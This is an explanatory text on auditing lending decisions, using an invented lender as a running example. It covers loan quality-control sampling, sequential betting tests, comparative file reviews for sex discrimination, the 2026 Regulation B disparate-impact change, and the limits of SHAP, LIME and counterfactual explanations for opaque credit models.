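Lenders sometimes don't even have to recalculate the inputs. Fannie Mae has a service that validates income and assets electronically, and its *Lender Prefunding Quality Control Review Process* (2026) excuses lenders from recalculating validated figures before they close a loan. They still have to check that the verification report is the right one and hasn't expired.

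### How mortgage lenders choose the loans

Fannie Mae's *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026) requires lenders to select closed loans at least once a month and finish the review cycle within 90 days. Each lender must review a random sample to determine its defect rate and a discretionary sample of risky loans, such as those that default soon after closing. The discretionary loans can't replace the random ones. For the random sample, a lender can take 10% of its monthly production or use a statistical sample with 95% confidence and a precision of 2% over six months.

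The 10% rule gives small lenders too few reviews to estimate their defect rates precisely, as the sampling formula would predict. A lender that closes 2,000 loans a month reviews 200, while one that closes 20 reviews two. After a year without finding a defect, the small lender has reviewed 24 loans and can say with 95% confidence only that its defect rate is below about 12%. The large lender can reach the same conclusion in its first month, after 24 reviews without a defect.

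According to Fannie Mae's *Quality Insider*, lenders that make up to 3,500 loans a year generally use the 10% method. The usual sample-size formula gives a similar cutoff. A lender that expects 2% of its loans to have defects needs about 189 files every six months to estimate the rate to within two percentage points. That is 10% of production for a lender making 3,780 loans a year, so a larger lender would review fewer files with the statistical method.

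Reviews before closing are more flexible, and lenders can combine full reviews with checks of a single element, such as income. These reviews can prevent a bad loan rather than only report it three months later. In April 2026, Fannie Mae dropped its fixed 10% minimum for them, according to *Fannie Mae reduces lender requirements* (2026) from the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), which represents small banks.

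In June, FHA stopped requiring lenders to search their loan performance data for patterns of noncompliance, or to have an appraiser revisit the property for at least 10% of the loans they review (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). HUD argued that reviewing loan quality exposes weak controls more directly than monitoring loan performance, and said lenders must still widen their reviews when they find a pattern of deficiencies. This argument is reasonable for scattered errors, but if an error affects one narrow group of borrowers, a small random sample may never include two of their loans, and searching all the loans might be the only way to see the pattern.

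HUD also made permanent an exception that lets lenders skip the normally required review of early defaults in disaster areas. After a hurricane, many borrowers default because they have lost their jobs or homes, and their files are no more likely than others to contain mistakes.

FHA itself also samples loans for defects. Willey (2026) reported in *FHA Loan Sample Sizes Decline Sharply in 2025* that the number of loans sampled appeared to fall in 2025, while the share with defects rose. Mortgage lending may have worsened, but the share would also have risen if FHA had cut its random reviews and kept the ones aimed at risky loans.

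None of these reviews of closed loans would find the 50 people whom the invented lender wrongly refused. FHA's 2015 handbook has a separate check for rejected applications. HUD's *Operational Compliance* (2015) requires lenders to review a random statistical sample of them every month, make sure the reasons for rejection were valid, and confirm that someone with enough authority agreed. A reviewer who got one of the 50 files would see that the applicant was refused for excessive debt payments at exactly 40% of income, and could look up the limit.

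### Testing decisions as they arrive

Auditors would often prefer to check files one by one and stop as soon as the answer is clear. This saves work, but each extra look at the results adds to the risk of being misled by chance. The Office of Thrift Supervision, then a federal supervisor of savings institutions, made an instructive mistake in *Sequential Sampling for Homogenous Assets for Low-Risk Institutions* (1995). It told examiners to review 15 loans and pass the portfolio if they found no exceptions. Otherwise, they could extend the sample to 25 loans and allow one exception, then to 34 and allow two, and finally to 43 and allow three.

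The office put the risk of passing a portfolio with more than 15% exceptions at 10%. That is about right for each stage alone. At an exception rate of exactly 15%, the chance of drawing 15 loans without an exception is 9%. But such a portfolio can pass at any of four stages, so its overall chance of passing is about 19%. The OCC's 2020 booklet replaced the office's sampling guidance.

Repeated testing can also cause false alarms. If an auditor tests a new sample every month and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%.

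Statisticians have developed tests that allow an auditor to look after every file. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes the idea as a bet against the hypothesis that everything is fine, where the bettor's winnings measure the evidence. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) applies it to the fairness of models already in use. *Correcting Split Selection in Online Decision Trees via Anytime-Valid Inference* (2026) gives the formula for the bettor's wealth, W, after each observation:

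Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + βₜΔₜ)

Here β is the share of wealth that the bettor stakes before seeing the result, and Δ is the gain or loss per unit staked. Suppose the invented lender accepts that up to 1% of its files contain data-entry errors. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before checking each file, bets 5% of their current wealth that it contains an error, at odds of 99 to 1. These odds are fair if exactly 1% of files have errors. The auditor's wealth is multiplied by 0.95 after a correct file and by 5.95 after a file with an error.

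If the true rate is 1% or lower, the auditor can't expect to make money, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many files the auditor checks. If the auditor raises an alarm at 20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. Two errors among the first 12 files would bring the wealth to 21 and trigger the alarm. If the true rate were 5%, the alarm would come after roughly 90 files on average.

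This bet reacts slowly to a problem that starts late. After 100 correct files, the wealth has fallen to 0.006, and it would take five errors in quick succession to raise it to 20. The lender could start a new test whenever it changes its software or hires clerks, but each new test adds another chance of a false alarm.

A lender may also want a separate test for each branch office or group of applicants. With twelve tests, the simplest way to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% is to raise each threshold from 20 to 240. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) reports that some earlier auditing work relied on this method, called the Bonferroni correction. The lender could instead average the twelve wealth figures and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. This would detect a problem sooner if it affected several offices, but the lender would still have to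 find out which ones.

Auditors usually also have a reporting deadline, and a strategy that works well over an unlimited period may be too cautious for them. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) studies how the bets should change under a fixed deadline. It also cites Koning and Van Meer, who found a way to make some ordinary fixed-size tests valid under continuous monitoring without reducing their chance of detecting a real problem.

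These tests are most useful where a lender expects some errors, as with typed data or officers' judgments. For the points on a readable scorecard, the lender can have the second program check every decision as it arrives. The programs should always agree, so the lender has reason to investigate the first disagreement without waiting for a statistical threshold.

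## Comparing similar applicants who were treated differently

A second program can check every score on a readable scorecard, but it can't check the overrides. If an officer approves one applicant with 110 points and refuses another with the same score, the refusal may be unlawful even if both scores are correct. To find such cases, reviewers do a comparative file review, checking file by file whether a lender treated similarly qualified applicants alike.

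Reviewers look for disparate treatment, but they don't have to prove that anyone was prejudiced. The OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023) explains that a difference in treatment without a legitimate reason can itself be a sign of intent.

Suppose the invented lender received 2,000 applications for one type of loan last year, half from women and half from men. Its cut-off was 120, so the 40 approvals below that score were low-side overrides:

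| Score | Women who applied | Women approved | Men who applied | Men approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 110 | 300 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| 110–119 | 200 | 10 | 150 | 30 |
| 120 or more | 500 | 500 | 700 | 700 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **510** | **1,000** | **730** |

### Choosing the files

The FDIC's *Consumer Compliance Examination Manual* (2025) tells examiners to draw two samples from the previous twelve months. One contains refused applications from the protected group (here, women), and the other contains approved applications from the control group (here, men). Lenders generally may not ask about sex or race on a consumer loan application, so examiners often have to infer these from other information, such as a first name, which usually indicates sex.

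The size of each sample depends on how many refusals or approvals there were:

| Files | Number in the period | Fewest to review | Most to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, protected group | 5–50 | All | 50 |
| | 51–150 | 51 | 100 |
| | More than 150 | 75 | 150 |
| Approvals, control group | 20–50 | 20 | Five times the first sample, up to 50 |
| | 51–250 | 51 | Five times the first sample, up to 125 |
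| | More than 250 | 100 | Five times the first sample, up to 300 |

The invented lender refused 490 women and approved 730 men, so examiners would review 75 to 150 of the refusals and 100 to 300 of the approvals. They can stay near the minimum if the bank has a strong compliance program. They normally don't attempt the comparison if there are fewer than five refusals or 20 approvals. For interest rates and other loan terms, they use smaller samples of approved borrowers, with at most 75 from the protected group and 100 from the control group.

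Examiners first put all the recorded overrides for the loan into the samples. They then look for marginal applicants, who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, because the agencies have found that discrimination is more likely in these cases. An officer has little room to favor someone with 60 points or to turn away someone with 190. Examiners fill any remaining places at random, so the samples are chosen mostly by judgment.

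A refusal can be marginal even when the applicant is far from the cut-off. In one of the FDIC's examples, an applicant's debt payments take 50% of income and the bank's limit is 36%, but the application lists enough savings to pay off some of the debts and bring the ratio down to the limit. Other marginal refusals include those that came suspiciously fast, or that rested on a harsh reading of an explanation another officer might have believed. Marginal approvals include those of applicants who barely met the standard, had a requirement waived or received unusual help.

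These procedures date from August 2025 and may soon change. The FDIC revised its compliance manual in August 2026 to carry out new rules on supervisory findings, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Finalize Standards For Unsafe Or Unsound Practices And MRAs*. More updates are due after another announcement on December 2, described in the National Law Review's *FDIC Shifts Consumer Compliance Exams Toward Legal Violations and Consumer Harm*.

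### Pairing refusals with approvals

Examiners group the refused women by the reason for refusal and rank each group by how close the women came to qualifying. They call the woman who came closest the benchmark. They then look for approved men who were no better qualified than she was on the factor that led to her refusal. If they find none, the bank has no difference in treatment to explain for that group.

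Suppose the lender limits debt payments to 40% of income and refused three women for exceeding the limit, at 42%, 45% and 51%, but approved a man at 44%. He was less qualified than the benchmark, the woman at 42%, so the examiners record an overlap. They then compare him with the other two women and find no overlap, because both had higher ratios than his.

The ratios in the files may already include help from the bank. In the FDIC's example, the bank chose to count a man's short-term overtime pay, which lowered his ratio to 42%. It refused a woman at 46% without counting hers, which would have lowered her ratio to 41%. The man looks better qualified in the files, so examiners have to recalculate the woman's ratio in the same way before comparing the two.

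### Applicant B and an existing customer

Applicant B is one of the 190 women refused with scores of 110 to 119. She has a clean payment record but uses 80% of her card limit. A new applicant, C, is one of the 30 men approved in that band. He has missed one payment, uses 45% of his card limit, has a 12-year-old account and spends 45% of his income on debt payments. The scorecard gives him 35, 30, 40 and 5 points for these, so he also scores 110. An officer approved him with the note "existing customer".

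To test low-side overrides, FDIC examiners find the lowest score at which the bank approved someone from the control group by override, which is C's 110. They then ask whether the reasons for any of those approvals also applied to women whom the bank refused at that score or above. B's application shows that she, like C, was an existing customer, having had a savings account with the lender for four years. The bank therefore has to explain why this helped C and not her.

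If B had not been a customer, the bank would have a real difference to point to, but examiners would still check it. The FDIC wants the bank to document that a customer relationship sometimes helped women as well, or that the lack of one counted against men. So examiners go back to the band from 110 to 119 and look up who had an account:

| Applicants with 110–119 points | Women | Women approved | Men | Men approved |
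|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | 12 | 8 (67%) | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| Everyone else | 188 | 2 (1%) | 110 | 2 (2%) |

This supports the bank, because under the FDIC's procedures examiners find no violation if similarly placed applicants in both groups received the favorable treatment about equally often and to a similar degree. With only twelve women, one different decision would have moved their approval rate by eight percentage points, but the pattern looks nothing like one in which the officers had approved 28 male customers and no female ones.

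B still has a grievance. Officers approved 36 customers in her band and refused her and 15 others, so being an existing customer doesn't explain the choice. The lender might say it meant customers of at least five years' standing, and examiners could look that up as well.

The bank might instead say the decisions on B and C were close calls. The FDIC accepts this explanation when applicants have different strengths and weaknesses that two underwriters could reasonably weigh differently, but not when the applicants are identical. The explanation arguably fits B and C, since she has the better payment record and he has the older account. Examiners should reject it if other files show that officers counted an old account in men's favor but ignored it for women.

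Some preferences are lawful even though they have little to do with credit risk. A bank may approve an otherwise unqualified man because an important customer referred him, while refusing a similar woman without such a connection. The FDIC tells examiners to be skeptical of this explanation if an ordinary prudent bank wouldn't value the connection. It also tells them to be skeptical of "gut feeling" and to ask what specific event or fact produced it.

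### Refusals above the cut-off

For high-side overrides, examiners reverse the test. Suppose that on another type of loan, an officer refused a woman because she had been in her job for less than a year, and that her 135 points were the highest score of any woman refused by override. Examiners check how long each man whom the lender approved with 135 points or fewer had been in his job.

If the lender approved a man with 125 points and eight months in his job, it has to explain why it refused her. He was the riskier borrower by its own scorecard, and its reason for refusing her applied equally to him. The lender might answer that her branch was stricter. Examiners would then want evidence that her branch was also strict with men and that the more lenient branch had served a similar proportion of women. Otherwise, the lender could send women to the stricter branch and attribute the result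 to local standards.

### When nobody can name the difference

In all these tests, someone has to name a factor that examiners can look up in other files, such as "customer for at least five years" or "less than a year in the job." An officer's feeling about the applicant doesn't qualify unless the officer can say what caused it.

An opaque model creates a similar difficulty. Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with several hundred decision trees, which put C just above the cut-off and B just below it, and nobody overrides the result. If asked which difference mattered, the lender can list every input on which B and C differ, but can't say in general how much each one counts. An explanation tool might identify B's short credit history as the main reason.

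Examiners would then look for approved men with equally short histories and would probably find some. The lender would reply that other inputs made up for the men's short histories. This may well be true, but the lender could say the same about any pair of applicants, so it wouldn't help examiners tell fair treatment from unfair treatment. On the scorecard, an applicant with a short history gets 15 fewer points than one with a medium-length history, and anyone can check that the same 15-point difference was applied to the men.

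A lender can reasonably defend an opaque model in a comparative file review. It can show that sex is not an input. When a bank uses credit scores, the FDIC tells examiners to concentrate on overrides, so a lender with an opaque model could do well if it explains its overrides carefully. It could do better than a lender with a clear scorecard whose officers write "customer" in one file and nothing in the next. The defense works because the review tests whether people departed from the model fairly and leaves the model's own weights largely unexamined.

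The FDIC also allows for reasons that appear only once. Examiners who can't check a factor for consistency may still accept it if the file documents it, a prudent bank would consider it, the bank's explanation is reasonable, and no other file suggests the bank used it selectively. This could cover an officer who refused an applicant because the applicant's employer was about to close. But the bank still has to name the factor before anyone can judge whether considering it was prudent.

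### Comparing groups instead of files

Statistical methods can cover all 2,000 applications. The adverse impact ratio is the simplest:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group / approval rate of the control group

The invented lender approved 51% of women and 73% of men, so the ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.70. A common benchmark is 0.8, the four-fifths rule from the 1978 US hiring guidelines. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) calls this rule ad hoc and proposes formal statistical tests instead, since the ratio in a small sample can fall below 0.8 by chance.

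The ratio doesn't show where a gap comes from. If officers had approved 20% of the women who scored from 110 to 119, as they did with men, the lender would have approved 30 more women and the ratio would have been 0.74. Most of the gap comes from the scores, and the ratio can't show whether the scores reflect real differences in risk. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) reports that courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants rather than of everyone who applied.

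A regression can make that comparison. For applicants with 110 to 119 points, an analyst could start with this equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + g × woman

p is the probability of approval, and "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. Officers approved ten women and refused 190, so women's odds of approval were 10 to 190, compared with 30 to 120 for men. The coefficient g is the logarithm of the ratio of women's odds to men's, or −1.56, which means that women's odds were about a fifth of men's. If sex made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 20,000 times.

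The analyst would normally add other qualifications to the equation. Adding whether someone is an existing customer removes most of the gap, as the earlier table suggests. An analyst who didn't know about that factor would have reported strong evidence of discrimination. File reviewers might find it in the officers' notes, but a regression can use it only if someone has recorded it for every applicant. The two methods work best together, because analysts can use the regression to decide which files to review and use the files to find factors missing from the regression.

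Adding the factor explains the officers' decisions but doesn't show that the factor is fair. In this band, 27% of men and 6% of women were existing customers, so the preference helps men far more often even if officers apply it equally. Similarly, a regression that treats the score as a qualification can miss unfairness in the score itself. If the scorecard penalizes short credit histories too heavily and women tend to have shorter ones, women's scores will be too low, and comparing them with men who have the same score won't reveal the problem.

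None of this requires anyone to read the model, so it is useful for opaque ones. Hurlin and colleagues tested several credit models for gender discrimination, using a database of retail borrowers. Their tests detected unfairness when gender was an input. Without gender, most of the models passed, but some highly nonlinear ones still failed. Such models can sometimes infer a person's group from a combination of other facts. The researchers also found that giving every applicant the same value for one well-chosen input could be enough to make a model pass, with little loss of accuracy.

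They also cite evidence that human discretion matters. Butler and colleagues compared people who applied for both a car loan and a higher credit-card limit in the same year. They found strong racial discrimination in car lending, which involves personal contact, and none in the mostly automated card decisions. However, Bartlett and colleagues found that online and traditional lenders had similar gaps between the rates they charged minority borrowers and other borrowers.

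For most loans other than mortgages, the analyst first has to estimate which group each applicant belongs to. Kumar and colleagues describe a method the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used to estimate race from surnames and addresses. It gives only probabilities, so it can support a finding about thousands of applicants but provides little evidence about B.

### Two accurate scorecards, two answers

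A lender can treat everyone consistently and still have drawn its line in the wrong place. Suppose its modelers also produced a second scorecard, which differs from the first in only two rows. It gives 70 points instead of 60 for a clean payment record, and ten fewer points for any account at least three years old. Applicants A and B, who have been on opposite sides of the cut-off throughout, now change places:

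| | First scorecard | Second scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant A (one missed payment, five-year-old account) | 120, approved | 110, refused |
| Applicant B (no missed payments, two-year-old account) | 110, refused | 120, approved |

The lender tests both scorecards on 1,000 past borrowers, some of whom it accepted years ago under a lower cut-off. Each scorecard would approve 800 of them, of whom 40 defaulted. But the two agree on only 740 approvals, so each would approve 60 people whom the other would refuse. Six people in each group of 60 defaulted. For these 120 borrowers, the decision depends on which of two equally accurate scorecards the lender happened to choose.

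Models that are about equally accurate overall can make different decisions about the same applicant, which is called model multiplicity. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote about it in 2001 as the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It probably matters most for applicants near the cut-off, who are also the people a comparative file review concentrates on.

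Either scorecard would pass a file review. Under the first, the lender can explain that A has an older account than B and show that every applicant received the same points for the same account age. Under the second, it can explain just as truthfully that B has the better payment record. Each explanation is consistent across the files, but neither gives a reason to choose that scorecard over the other.

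If two models are readable, a validator can see that they differ in how much weight they give a clean record compared with a long history, and can ask the modelers and loan officers to debate it. If the models are opaque, the lender can still run both and list the people whose results differ, which is worth doing. It could send those cases to an underwriter, but it would have only a list of names, without a specific question about credit that someone could answer.

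Small technical choices can have the same effect. Hurlin and colleagues found that the settings that control how a model learns, such as how deep each tree can grow, strongly affected its fairness. They consider this an important operational risk for lenders using machine learning. A modeler who adjusted those settings only for accuracy could change how the model treats women without noticing.

Multiplicity also gives lenders a chance to reduce disparities. Suppose that 20 of the 60 people approved only by the first scorecard are women, compared with 35 of the 60 approved only by the second. The second would approve 15 more women with no more defaults. In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff first shows that a practice burdens a protected group disproportionately, and the lender can then show a business need for it. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the lender refused to use a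 less discriminatory alternative, which the second scorecard could be.

### The change to Regulation B

Regulation B no longer supports disparate-impact claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published the change on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. Since 1977, the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", the older name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. The new text states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for such a test. A neutral criterion is still unlawful if it stands in for a protected trait and someone designed or applied it intending to favor or disadvantage people on that basis.

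The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains the Bureau's reasons in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, and the Bureau argues that this wording does not mention effects. It thinks earlier regulators relied too much on legislative history. It also argues that liability for effects may push lenders to balance outcomes by race, which could conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

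The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, answers these points in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It argues that Congress modeled the Act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had accepted the effects test in 1971. Regulators and courts then read the Act the same way for decades, and Congress amended it several times without objecting. The NCLC also criticizes the process, which gave the public 32 days to comment and drew more than 60,000 comments.

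The legislative history gives the critics a strong argument, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. In 2015 it held that the Fair Housing Act does, relying partly on that law's wording, so neither side can be sure of winning.

Two lawsuits are challenging the change. Two consumer groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, filed the first in Washington on May 27 with BLDS and SolasAI. BLDS and SolasAI are fair lending compliance firms, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Consumer groups, vendors sue CFPB over changes to fair lending enforcement* (2026), so they may also lose business if lenders stop testing for disparate impact. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* gives January 12, 2027 as the deadline for the final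 brief.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit in that state on October 29. The suit also challenges new limits on lending programs for disadvantaged groups and the narrowing of a ban on discouraging people from applying, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs.

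In the meantime, lenders can't safely stop checking for disparate impact. Disparate impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and other home loans, although the Department of Housing and Urban Development has proposed repealing its own regulation on them. Greenberg Traurig cites New York and Illinois as states whose own laws allow such claims for credit, and New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of its state's law on the day the federal rule came out. Private plaintiffs can still argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, courts need not defer to the Bureau's reading of the Act.

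The dispute may affect credit scores less in practice than one might expect. Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet successfully challenged traditional credit scores on grounds of disparate impact, partly because regulators had been generous about what counted as a business need. Still, the possibility of a claim gave lenders a reason to look for models like the second scorecard.

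For federal examiners, the change puts more weight on the reasons for individual decisions. The FDIC had already stopped evaluating disparate impact by August 2025 (*IV-4 References*, 2025), and the OCC removed it from its fair lending booklet that July. Jones Walker's *Compliance Update* (2026) reports that an FDIC examiner told bankers in November that examiners still look for comparative evidence of disparate treatment. Her examples of risk factors included a lack of clear guidance on overriding credit scores. A regression can still help show a pattern of disparate treatment, but the bank will usually respond with reasons for its decisions, which examiners then have to check in the files.

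Examiners who looked at effects could have questioned the invented lender's preference for existing customers, because so few of the women in the band were customers. Examiners who look only at treatment will ask whether officers applied the preference equally to women and men. Last year's figures suggest they did, so these examiners would let the preference stand.

If the lender automates every decision and forbids overrides, there may be no individual reasons to compare. A model that weighs short credit histories too heavily would do so for every applicant, so a review limited to disparate treatment would find nothing unless someone had chosen that input as a stand-in for sex or race. Evidence of that choice would be in the modelers' records of why they included the input. An opaque model with thousands of inputs may have no such record for any particular input, because the software selected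 them.

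## Testing a model that cannot be read

When software has selected a model's inputs and nobody can state the model's rule, auditors have to learn about the model by experiment. They can change an applicant's data and see what happens to the score. They can also use an explanation tool, a method for estimating which inputs drove a finished model's output.

Suppose the invented lender has replaced its scorecard with several hundred decision trees and kept its cut-off of 120. The trees deduct 40 points when an applicant uses more than 70% of their card limit and their oldest account is under three years old. Nobody has written this condition down, and the auditor doesn't know it exists. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume card use and account age have no other effect on the score.

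### Changing the data and watching the score

Applicant B uses 80% of her card limit and has a two-year-old account, and the trees give her 110 points. The auditor lowers her card use to 60%, and her score rises to 150. The auditor then returns her card use to 80% and changes her account age to four years, and the score is again 150. Applicant D differs from B only in having a 12-year-old account. D scores 150, and lowering D's card use does not change the score.

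These few runs suggest the condition only because the auditor happened to pick the two inputs that matter together. For a model with 50 inputs, trying just one high and one low value of each gives about a million billion combinations. Many of them describe people who can't exist, such as someone whose card use averaged 80% over the past year but never went above 50%. The auditor learns little from such a person's score about how the model treats real applicants.

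A counterfactual is the smallest change that would reverse a decision. B would get a loan if she lowered her card use to 70%, or if she applied again once her account was three years old. Applicants can often act on this kind of explanation. But the tool's designer has to decide what "smallest" means, and it isn't obvious whether ten percentage points of card use is a smaller change than one year of account age.

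### Dividing up the blame

Some tools fit a simple model that approximates the lender's model around one applicant. The best known, LIME, makes up many applicants, scores them with the lender's model, and fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the applicants closest to B. Its coefficients serve as the explanation. A linear model can be a good approximation near B even if it is poor elsewhere, but with these trees it is poor even near B, because her score jumps by 40 points at a boundary.

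Another popular tool, SHAP, estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. They divide the winnings of a team among its players according to what each player adds. In a credit model, the players are the inputs, and the quantity to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and that of a reference applicant. The Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = sum over all sets S of |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

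Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference applicant's values. The formula gives the average change in the score when input i is switched from the reference value to the applicant's, taken over every possible order of switching the inputs one at a time.

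For B, take a reference applicant who uses 45% of the card limit and has a five-year-old account. If the tool switches card use first, nothing happens, and switching account age then costs 40 points. In the opposite order, account age costs nothing and card use costs 40. Each input gets the average, 20 points:

| Applicant | Card use | Oldest account | Points deducted | Blame on card use | Blame on account age |
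|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 5 years | 0 | – | – |
| B | 80% | 2 years | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 80% | 12 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both explanations are right, but the 20 points in B's explanation are her share of a deduction that depends on another fact about her. An auditor who concluded from B's explanation that using 80% of a card limit lowers a score by 20 points would expect D to lose 20 points, but D loses none. On the old scorecard, moving from the middle band of card use to the highest lowered every applicant's score by 20 points, so an auditor could apply that figure to every file.

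B could also misread the figure. If she lowered her card use to 70%, she would gain 40 points, not 20.

The blame also depends on the reference applicant. Suppose the lender instead compares B with the average of all applicants. Suppose also that 30% of applicants use more than 70% of their limit, 20% have no account as old as three years, and the two facts are unrelated. B's card use then gets 16.8 points of blame and her account age gets 20.8. By the same comparison, D's card use gets 2.8 points of blame, although lowering it would gain D nothing, and D's old account gets 5.2 points of credit.

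Regulation B leaves this choice largely to the lender. Its official interpretation lets lenders compare a refused applicant with people who scored at or just above the cut-off, with the average applicant, or in another way that gives similar results (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, 2023). Two lenders with identical models could therefore rank the reasons for B's refusal differently.

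### Explanations that have to fit other applicants

Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023) set a stricter standard in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. Their explanations take the form "for everyone who meets these conditions, the model predicts this". The applicant must meet the conditions, and every past applicant who met them must have received the same prediction.

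Under this standard, the lender couldn't explain B's refusal by her card use alone, because D uses just as much of the limit and got a loan. The lender would also have to cite account age. If someone with high card use and a new account had still scored 120 because the rest of their record was very good, the explanation would need a third condition.

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) gives an example from the home-equity records that FICO released for its contest. One applicant had an external risk estimate below 63 and used more than 73% of the available revolving credit. The model predicted a high risk of default for all 700 people in the data who met both conditions. An auditor can use such a statement much like a written rule. If the lender approves someone with an estimate of 60 who uses 80% of the available credit, the auditor has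 a reason to ask why. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) also uses these rules to find similar past cases, which would help in a comparative file review.

However, the rules describe patterns in the model's predictions and don't show how the model calculates those predictions. They also may not hold for the next applicant. If someone had fixed the two conditions in advance and then found no exception among 700 people, the sampling formula would put the exception rate below about 0.43% with 95% confidence. But the software searched for conditions that had no exceptions in those same records, so the true rate could be higher.

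Such rules can also be hard to find. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) therefore allows a rule some exceptions so that it can cover more people. This makes the rule less useful to an auditor, because a refused applicant who meets its conditions might be one of the exceptions.

### Tests of the tools on credit data

FinRegLab, a US nonprofit, and Stanford researchers tested how well explanation tools work on credit models. Blattner, Stark and colleagues selected 3,000 credit card applicants with a predicted default risk above 10% from a national sample of credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017, and treated them as refused. Five companies and four open-source tools each identified the four inputs that contributed most to each refusal. The researchers applied the tools to a logistic regression and to more complex models, including boosted trees and a neural network that used hundreds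 of inputs.

In one test, they looked for another applicant who matched the refused one as closely as possible on the four named inputs, and checked whether the model would have approved that person. This is close to what a file reviewer does. The table shows the share of matches that the model would have approved, so a lower figure is better:

| How the tool chose the four inputs | Logistic regression | Complex models |
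|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest contributions toward refusal | 9% | 4% |
| LIME | 18% | 28% |
| At random | 27% | 33% |

The best tools did well, even on complex models. The test matched people on all four inputs at once, so this result is consistent with the example of B and D. Someone who matched B on both card use and account age would lose the same 40 points. Auditors who consider all four reasons and their values together will usually find that similar people got the same answer, but they can easily be wrong if they apply a single reason to someone else.

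The 4% may also understate the problem for marginal applicants. The researchers drew their 3,000 refusals at random, and many were far from the approval threshold, where a close match would almost certainly be refused too. They left a separate analysis of marginal applicants to future work.

The tools often gave different reasons for the same refusal. Two tools shared an average of 1.76 of their four inputs on the logistic regression, but 0.74 on the complex models. Some of this disagreement is superficial, because a complex model might use payments 30, 60 and 90 days late as separate inputs. When the researchers grouped similar inputs, the overlap on complex models rose to 1.50. Pairs of tools from the best-performing group, which all used SHAP in the same way, shared an average of 1.79 inputs without any grouping. So even two good tools would differ on about two of the four reasons they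 gave an applicant.

The researchers also asked companies how each applicant could qualify within a year. The suggested changes would have led to approval for 80% of applicants under the logistic regression, with an average of eight changes each, and for 36% under the boosted trees, with an average of 62. One company reached 98% on the boosted trees, but it changed an average of 235 inputs per applicant. Paying off one card would alter dozens of inputs at once, so an applicant wouldn't have to make 235 separate changes. But people may respond in ways the calculation leaves out, such as paying off a card with a personal loan.

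This study compared tools with each other and with random choices because nobody knew the true reasons for any refusal. The data provider also hid the names of some inputs, so the researchers couldn't test the last step, in which a lender turns the four inputs into the reasons it sends to the applicant.

### How many tests an auditor needs

In *XAudit* (2022), Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri worked out how much explanations can speed up an audit. An outside auditor submits invented applicants to a lender that keeps its model secret, to find out whether the model is sensitive to one input, such as sex. The model is sensitive if at least two applicants who differ only in that input get different decisions.

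If the model gives no explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in sex. If 1% of all possible pairs get different decisions, testing 299 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, by the same formula that gives the sample size for files. With a readable scorecard, the auditor needs no pairs and can simply check whether the table has a row for sex.

Counterfactual explanations help the auditor most. If the lender uses a linear model and truthfully reports the closest applicant who would get the opposite decision, one query is enough to check whether the model uses sex. The two applicants differ in each input in proportion to its weight, so if they have the same sex, sex has no weight in the model. Another kind of explanation, an anchor, gives a range around the applicant within which the decision stays the same. In the worst case, the auditor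 learns no more from anchors than from the decisions alone, but with typical anchors the auditor needed many fewer queries in the researchers' experiments.

For a single decision tree, the lender can report the path of questions that led to the answer. In the worst case, the number of queries an auditor needs grows in proportion to the size of the tree. In tests on credit-default data, Yadav and colleagues needed an average of 17 to 54 queries to detect the use of an applicant's sex, compared with 176 to 905 for random testing. The largest of these trees had about a thousand nodes. The result doesn't directly cover a model that adds up the outputs of several hundred trees.

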